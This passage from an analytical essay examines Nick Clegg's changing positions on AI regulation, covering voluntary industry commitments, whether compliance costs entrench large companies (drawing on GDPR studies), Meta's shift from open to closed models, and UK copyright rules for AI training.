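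The scores also cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Meta, which scored 67%, might have scored the same without signing. Testing this would require knowing what Meta would have done otherwise, which no one had asked the companies to record.

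Fist had anticipated this problem in July 2023, when he wanted the promises paired with a way for companies to prove they had kept them, because doing something on paper is very different from doing it well enough to reduce the risk. No such mechanism followed. Two years later, academics were using blog posts and technical reports to work out whether the companies had kept their promises. The 53% figure is a poor result for a policy meant to earn public trust, but I would not call it proof of bad faith, given how little the companies were required to disclose.

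### "Marking your own homework"

At Davos, Clegg had heard a warning about self-regulation from Karoline Edtstadler, then Austria's minister for the EU. He had just told the panel that hate speech on Facebook had fallen for "one reason alone", AI. Edtstadler replied that it had been hard work to get there. She recalled that when she was drafting a law in 2020 to deal with hatred on online platforms, the social media companies told her that no legislation was necessary because they were already dealing with the problem themselves. By 2024 an EU law, the Digital Services Act, obliged them to act.

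Clegg moved unevenly towards binding rules in public. In August 2023 he said some new laws would be needed, but that November he warned against premature calls for regulation, as Fortune (2023) reported. In 2025 he called it "ludicrous" to treat all regulation as a brake on innovation. On 24 September 2026, he told the HumanX conference in Amsterdam that the idea of AI labs voluntarily doing their own thing was "not going to work", and that "marking your own homework for the next 10, 20 years" was not going to happen either, Constantin reports.

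The baseline standards Clegg wanted instead would apply to every company, which would solve the watermark problem because no image generator could stay out. But he did not settle who would write the standards or punish a company that ignored them. His interviewer, Hadas Gold of CNN, asked about reports that Mark Zuckerberg had resisted a proposed standards body modelled on FINRA. Clegg replied that he no longer spoke for Meta and had not followed Zuckerberg's comments. FINRA is a private organisation that American stockbrokers must join. It writes rules for them and can fine them, under the supervision of a federal agency. A similar body for AI would be a plausible way to do what Clegg described.

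Clegg's standards would not necessarily require testing before release. This is odd, because in 2023 Meta voluntarily promised the White House that it would have its most powerful new models tested before releasing them. On this point, his binding standards might require less than Meta had already promised. They could still be more effective, since a modest duty enforced by fines may change a company's behaviour more than an ambitious voluntary promise. But testing an openly released model only after its release would be too late.

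Clegg arguably reversed his position. In 2023 he praised voluntary promises as a model for governments and warned against hasty laws, but three years later he said voluntary action would not work. He had also changed jobs. Binding standards would have constrained Meta while he worked there, but now they would mostly constrain other people's companies.

Clegg could fairly reply that a first step implies that more will follow. He said in 2023 that AI needed regulation, and he signed on to a process that the White House described as leading to binding obligations. Even when he spoke of "the next 10, 20 years", he was objecting to indefinite self-regulation, not conceding that it was wrong to start with it.

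I find this second reading more convincing, but with a large reservation. Clegg never said in 2023 when the next step should come or what would show that the first had failed, so almost any later position would have been consistent with what he said. His sense of urgency did change, and the reason he gave was the public backlash. He did not cite the companies' record on their promises, and his Terminator remarks a month later suggest that he had not become more worried about the technology. If the backlash faded, he would lose his stated reason for binding standards, even though the gaps in the 2023 promises would remain.

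The American government took the opposite approach. On 29 September 2026, five days after Clegg spoke in Amsterdam, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a new set of voluntary commitments. The comedian Jon Stewart mocked the accord on *The Daily Show*, according to International Business Times UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026). In mid-October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was still calling for robust regulation and said Trump opposed the idea but China did not, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI* (2026).

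## Whether heavy rules favour the largest companies

Anthropic is one of the richest AI companies, so when its co-founder asks for robust regulation, some people suspect the company wants to keep competitors out. Such suspicions were common by May 2023, as the title of The Economist's *Why tech giants want to strangle AI with red tape* (2023) suggests. Ben Werdmuller, who blogs about technology and society, quoted a news report in which critics of Big Tech said Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported regulation "as a way to lock out upstart challengers".

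Clegg argued directly against concentration, saying repeatedly that a few rich companies should not control AI. The further claim that heavy regulation would keep them in control is an inference from his speeches. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Foundation models cost billions, so few companies can build them.
2. Licences would add to the cost, and limits on open release would stop those few companies from sharing what they build.
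3. Newcomers would suffer most from both.
4. Power over AI would stay with a few companies.

Clegg often said that few companies can build foundation models and that this gives them too much power. In July 2023 he argued in the Financial Times that control of such basic technology by "just a few large corporations" could not last, according to National Technology News' *Openness around AI is ‘the way forward’*. At Davos in January 2024 he said the world could not leave AI to "a handful of West Coast companies" with enough chips, money and data, or let them keep it "under lock and key". That April, at Meta's London offices, he said that AI staying in the "clammy hands" of a few large Californian companies was "not going to stick" (City AM's *AI can’t be kept in the ‘clammy hands’ of Big Tech*). At Chatham House later that year he said the companies that could build foundation models were a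 handful on America's west coast, one or two in China, Mistral in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany and basically none in Britain.

He said much less about what regulation would do to newcomers. He came closest at Davos, when he complained that people were using distant dangers as a reason against open release, but that complaint was about fear, not the price of a licence. His colleague Rob Sherman told a House of Lords inquiry that very few companies could build a model if it took a large data centre (Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, 2023), but he was talking about the cost of computing, which would be the same without regulation.

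### What a licence would cost

Fixed compliance costs favour large companies. If a government required a licence that cost $10 million in tests, lawyers and paperwork, that would be 0.025% of the roughly $40 billion Meta spent on AI data centres in 2024, but a fifth of the cash of a start-up with $50 million in the bank.

If foundation models cost billions, a start-up with $50 million could not build one anyway, and anybody who can raise billions can find another ten million for a licence. Requiring a licence for the largest models would therefore have little effect on who builds them. It would do serious damage if it also applied to a small company that adapts a finished model for, say, dentists.

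Legislators can avoid favouring the largest companies by exempting small developers or setting a threshold for the heaviest rules. The EU AI Act, for instance, applies its strictest duties on models only to those trained with the most computing power. A company adapting a model for dentists would use a tiny fraction of that amount.

At the "clammy hands" event, Clegg called size thresholds a "rather crude rule of thumb" and said that smaller models, fine-tuned for particular purposes, might deserve more scrutiny than big ones. He was right that size is a poor guide to danger, since a small model trained on the genomes of viruses could be more dangerous than a giant chatbot. But small companies make small fine-tuned models, so regulators following his advice would inspect more start-ups. Anyone worried about entrenching incumbents should therefore prefer size thresholds.

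### What happened after the GDPR

The most useful evidence on compliance costs comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which regulators began to enforce on 25 May 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, a marketing professor at Boston University, and two colleagues tracked which outside vendors more than 27,000 top websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. The sites were more likely to keep the top vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

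*Privacy & market concentration* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, reports that websites facing greater penalties dropped more vendors, which makes it more likely that the law caused the drop. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose, with most vendors losing market share.

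Part of the explanation is that larger firms have more resources for compliance, as Johnson and colleagues noted in a presentation. They also thought websites might prefer large vendors because their products are better or because, in a passage MediaPost quotes, they "may limit legal risk by offering superior regulatory compliance". A small vendor could then lose customers even if it could afford good legal advice.

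A law could exempt a small AI company from all the paperwork, but a hospital might still buy from Microsoft because it fears a lawsuit if the small company's product goes wrong. The exemption might even make the hospital more nervous, since nobody would have checked the product.

The 15% and 17% figures are limited evidence because they describe a single week, and AdExchanger's *Privacy Regs Like GDPR Hurt Competition In The Short Term, Study Finds* presents the damage as short-term. The GDPR also covers companies of every size, unlike a rule that applies only above a threshold. Still, the studies show that a well-meant law can help the largest companies. According to AdExchanger, Google and Facebook gained, and Clegg joined Facebook later that year.

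### Open release and Meta's interest

The argument is stronger when applied to open release. If the law forbids developers to publish weights, a start-up that cannot build a foundation model must rent access from one of a few companies, on whatever terms they set. Clegg said in the Financial Times that openness gave start-ups and researchers "access to tools they could never build themselves". At Chatham House he said that people had downloaded versions of Llama about 350 million times, and that Meta received none of the users' data. A government could therefore run the model on its own machines for the health service, intelligence or defence. Clegg thought Britain would be "mad" not to support open release, because it was not going to build its own foundation models fast enough.

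Concentration can make AI easier for governments to control. At the Lords hearing, the Bishop of Leeds cited the view of Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the British government's AI taskforce, that a closed system offers something closer to an off switch. Wendy Hall had worried about losing that control when Meta released Llama 2. Owen Larter of Microsoft told the committee that developers should think very carefully before openly releasing the next generation of models, though Microsoft was the main backer of OpenAI, which sold access to closed models.

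Meta accepted that some models should stay closed. Sherman told the committee that the company was "not dogmatic" about openness. Joelle Pineau, who ran the company's AI research, said at the "clammy hands" event that Meta was withholding a speech generator because the potential for misuse was too great. So the disagreement was over which models are too dangerous to publish and who should decide.

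Clegg also told Chatham House that "open-source always wins out", citing the victory of the Linux operating system over Microsoft's software. Linux did win on servers. But later in the same interview, while discussing age limits for social media, he called Apple's iOS and Google's Android the two chokepoints of the modern internet. Android is built on Linux and its core is open source, but Google controls it, largely through the app store and services it bundles with the system. Publishing code or model weights does not by itself stop one company from dominating a market.

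Clegg acknowledged that Meta gave Llama away "partly because we feel we can afford to", since its money came from advertising. OpenAI needed people to pay for its models, so a good free alternative put pressure on OpenAI's prices and cost Meta little. Sherman said openness was "not only altruistic", because outsiders helped improve the technology. Meta was an incumbent in social media but a challenger in AI, so it was well placed to oppose concentration in AI.

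Start-ups did get Llama, so none of this makes Clegg's argument wrong, but it does suggest that Meta would share its models only as long as doing so suited the company. By 2026 Meta was no longer publishing its strongest models. That April it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its earlier strategy. In August Mark Zuckerberg published an essay warning against letting a select few control superintelligence, and Meta openly released a small model, Muse Glimmer, the same day (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). On 12 October Meta announced what its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models" and offered access through its own API, which lets developers use a model without having its weights. At Chatham House, Clegg had contrasted this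 arrangement with Meta's approach at the time.

Three days later Meta published the weights of a weaker model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says it can run on two Apple desktop computers, so it is still very useful to anyone without a data centre. But Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reports that the licence requires companies selling the model as a hosted service to get a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million a year. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, puts the threshold at $20 million a month. The licence also forbids military use, which rules out the defence ministries Clegg had in mind.

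Clegg had left Meta by then and did not make these decisions. But no regulator told Meta to keep Muse Wonder closed. The company that had done most to promote open release in America withheld its best model for commercial reasons, and start-ups lost access to it. A ban on open release would be worse for start-ups, but even without a ban, companies can choose to keep their models closed.

They have mostly turned to China. Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models that were better than the best Western ones available before Muse Spark Open and another American model came out that week. This weakens the claim that only a handful of Californian companies can build such models, and it is the best evidence for Clegg's view that openness spreads power.

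### Countries that regulate alone

Clegg similarly argues that if one place has strict rules, the industry will grow elsewhere and the strict place will end up depending on it. His main example at Chatham House was training data. He said the EU appeared to have told Meta that it could not train on public European material, so Europeans would be left with "hand me down AI models from California" that lacked knowledge of their languages or landmarks. Britain, he said, had basically the same data protection law but could take a "more nimble approach".

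Clegg's worry about quality is reasonable, but Meta would also have reason to raise it if it wanted the data. Walsh (2024), in *Meta's Clegg tries to shame EU into dismantling consumer protections*, argued that talk of Europe falling behind was only an attempt to get people's personal data. The dispute turned out to be mostly about when Meta could start using the data. In 2025 Meta began training on public posts by European adults after offering them a form to object, and the GDPR stayed in force.

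Walsh was responding to an interview in which Clegg told the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that all the big AI companies were Chinese or American, and that almost all of Europe's top hundred companies were more than 40 years old. The age of those European companies suggests a cause other than AI rules. The GDPR took effect in 2018 and the AI Act entered into force in 2024, so neither can explain why Europe produced so few very large companies in the 1990s.

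Constantin reports that by September 2026 Clegg was saying the AI Act could put European AI companies at a significant disadvantage. American and Chinese companies must also obey the Act when they sell in Europe, but European start-ups tend to face it sooner. A French start-up usually finds its first customers in Europe, while an American one can grow at home under lighter rules and hire compliance staff later. This disadvantage is real, but nobody can measure much of it yet because most high-risk duties have been postponed to December 2027.

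Clegg's better complaint is about the number of regulators. The EU has 27 national data protection authorities, and Germany alone has 17, all applying a law that predates generative AI. A company with two hundred lawyers can cope with that much more easily than a company with two. This is the most convincing version of the argument that heavy rules entrench the largest companies. A single regulator would remedy the problem without requiring Europe to give up any protection. Clegg also blamed a shortage of capital and a fragmented market, which lighter AI rules would do little to fix.

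Clegg applied the same logic to America. Albergotti (2025), in *Former Meta exec Nick Clegg*, quotes his warning that a protectionist American policy on AI would push other countries to build their own industries or turn to China for support. In 2026 he himself recommended that Britain do something similar. He said in City AM's *UK is of ‘marginal relevance’* that the leading open models were "now all Chinese" and that he would not be "particularly squeamish" about Britain using them, since it could run them on its own computers and customise them.

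### Asking artists first

In May 2025, Clegg applied the argument to British copyright. AI companies train their models on huge numbers of books, songs and articles, many of them under copyright. An opt-out rule lets a company use a work unless the owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires it to get permission first. Clegg accepted the opt-out as "not unreasonable" but said that requiring permission, if Britain did so alone, would "basically kill the AI industry in this country overnight" (The Decoder's *a mandatory AI training opt-in would kill the UK's AI industry*).

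Clegg's reason was practical. He did not know how a company could ask everyone for permission, and said in Music In Africa's *Nick Clegg warns copyright permission laws could cripple AI industry* that the demand "just collides with the physics of the technology itself".

Elton John, Paul McCartney and other artists replied that technology companies should not exploit their work without consent, and that the government's plans threatened the livelihoods of millions of people in the creative industries. An opt-out also leaves most of the work to the artist. A novelist would have to learn that a company wanted her book, find the right form and repeat this for every developer. Her objection might not be attached to a pirated copy, and it would come too late if the company had already trained its model.

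An opt-out is therefore of little use unless companies disclose what they train on, and Parliament had just rejected a proposal for more transparency. Clegg has since sided with the artists on transparency, at least in general terms. After the book came out, he told Thought Economics that companies "should be required to be much more open about how models are trained".

Clegg's word "physics" is wrong, because nothing physical stops a company from training only on works it has permission to use. Meta argued more carefully that licensing would cost too much and that no market existed for the amount of data it needed. That argument is not decisive either, because AI companies could do something similar to radio stations, which pay a collecting society that shares out the money instead of asking each songwriter for permission. The payments might be tiny, though, and large companies could afford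 the fees more easily than start-ups.

Requiring AI companies to get permission before using protected work might well entrench the incumbents. But the artists are smaller than any AI company, so concern for the weaker party does not obviously favour start-ups over songwriters. Vince Chhabria, an American judge hearing a case against Meta, pointed out that companies were using protected work to build a product that could create "an infinite number of competing products". In June 2025 he ruled for Meta, largely because the writers suing it had offered too little evidence of harm to their market.

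Clegg's strongest point was about Britain acting alone. A developer can train a model in Texas and sell access to it in London, so a British rule might move the training abroad and leave the artists unpaid anyway. This is at least as good an argument for an international agreement, or for a condition on selling models in Britain, as it is for the opt-out.

Clegg's prediction that strict copyright rules would kill Britain's AI industry looks exaggerated a year later. In 2026 he told City AM that the British government had sided with the rights holders, which he now called "a perfectly logical decision", and that no one trained large foundation models in Britain. He also blamed energy prices, and according to The PIE News he said the two together "virtually rule it out". Strict copyright rules may have deprived Britain of the chance to train models, which is a serious loss, but the country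 still had an AI industry. Clegg had himself joined the board of Nscale, a data-centre company valued at $14.6 billion that planned a large site in Essex.

### The power paradox

In Amsterdam in September 2026, Clegg described what he called the power paradox of generative AI. He said the technology empowers each individual, but is so centralising and needs so much capital that it concentrates power in a small number of people. For example, a freelance programmer with a team of AI agents can now do work that used to take a whole firm. Her competitors can too, and many of these programmers rent their agents from the same few companies, which can raise prices or cut off access.

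If the cost of computing causes the concentration, repealing regulation will not fix it, because chips and electricity cost the same with or without an AI Act. The paradox does support leaving room for open release, so that programmers can run models nobody can take away from them. It also supports supervising the few companies that hold the power, because their customers can do little to supervise them. On balance, it is an argument for more rules, if they apply mainly to those companies.

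Clegg supported rules, but he wanted baseline standards that apply to everybody, which would include the start-ups he has worried about since 2023. A law that applied to everybody helped Google and Facebook in 2018. To protect newcomers, his standards would have to be light for most companies and much heavier for those that can spend billions on a model. The simplest way to separate the two groups is a threshold, a rule of thumb that Clegg called crude in 2024.
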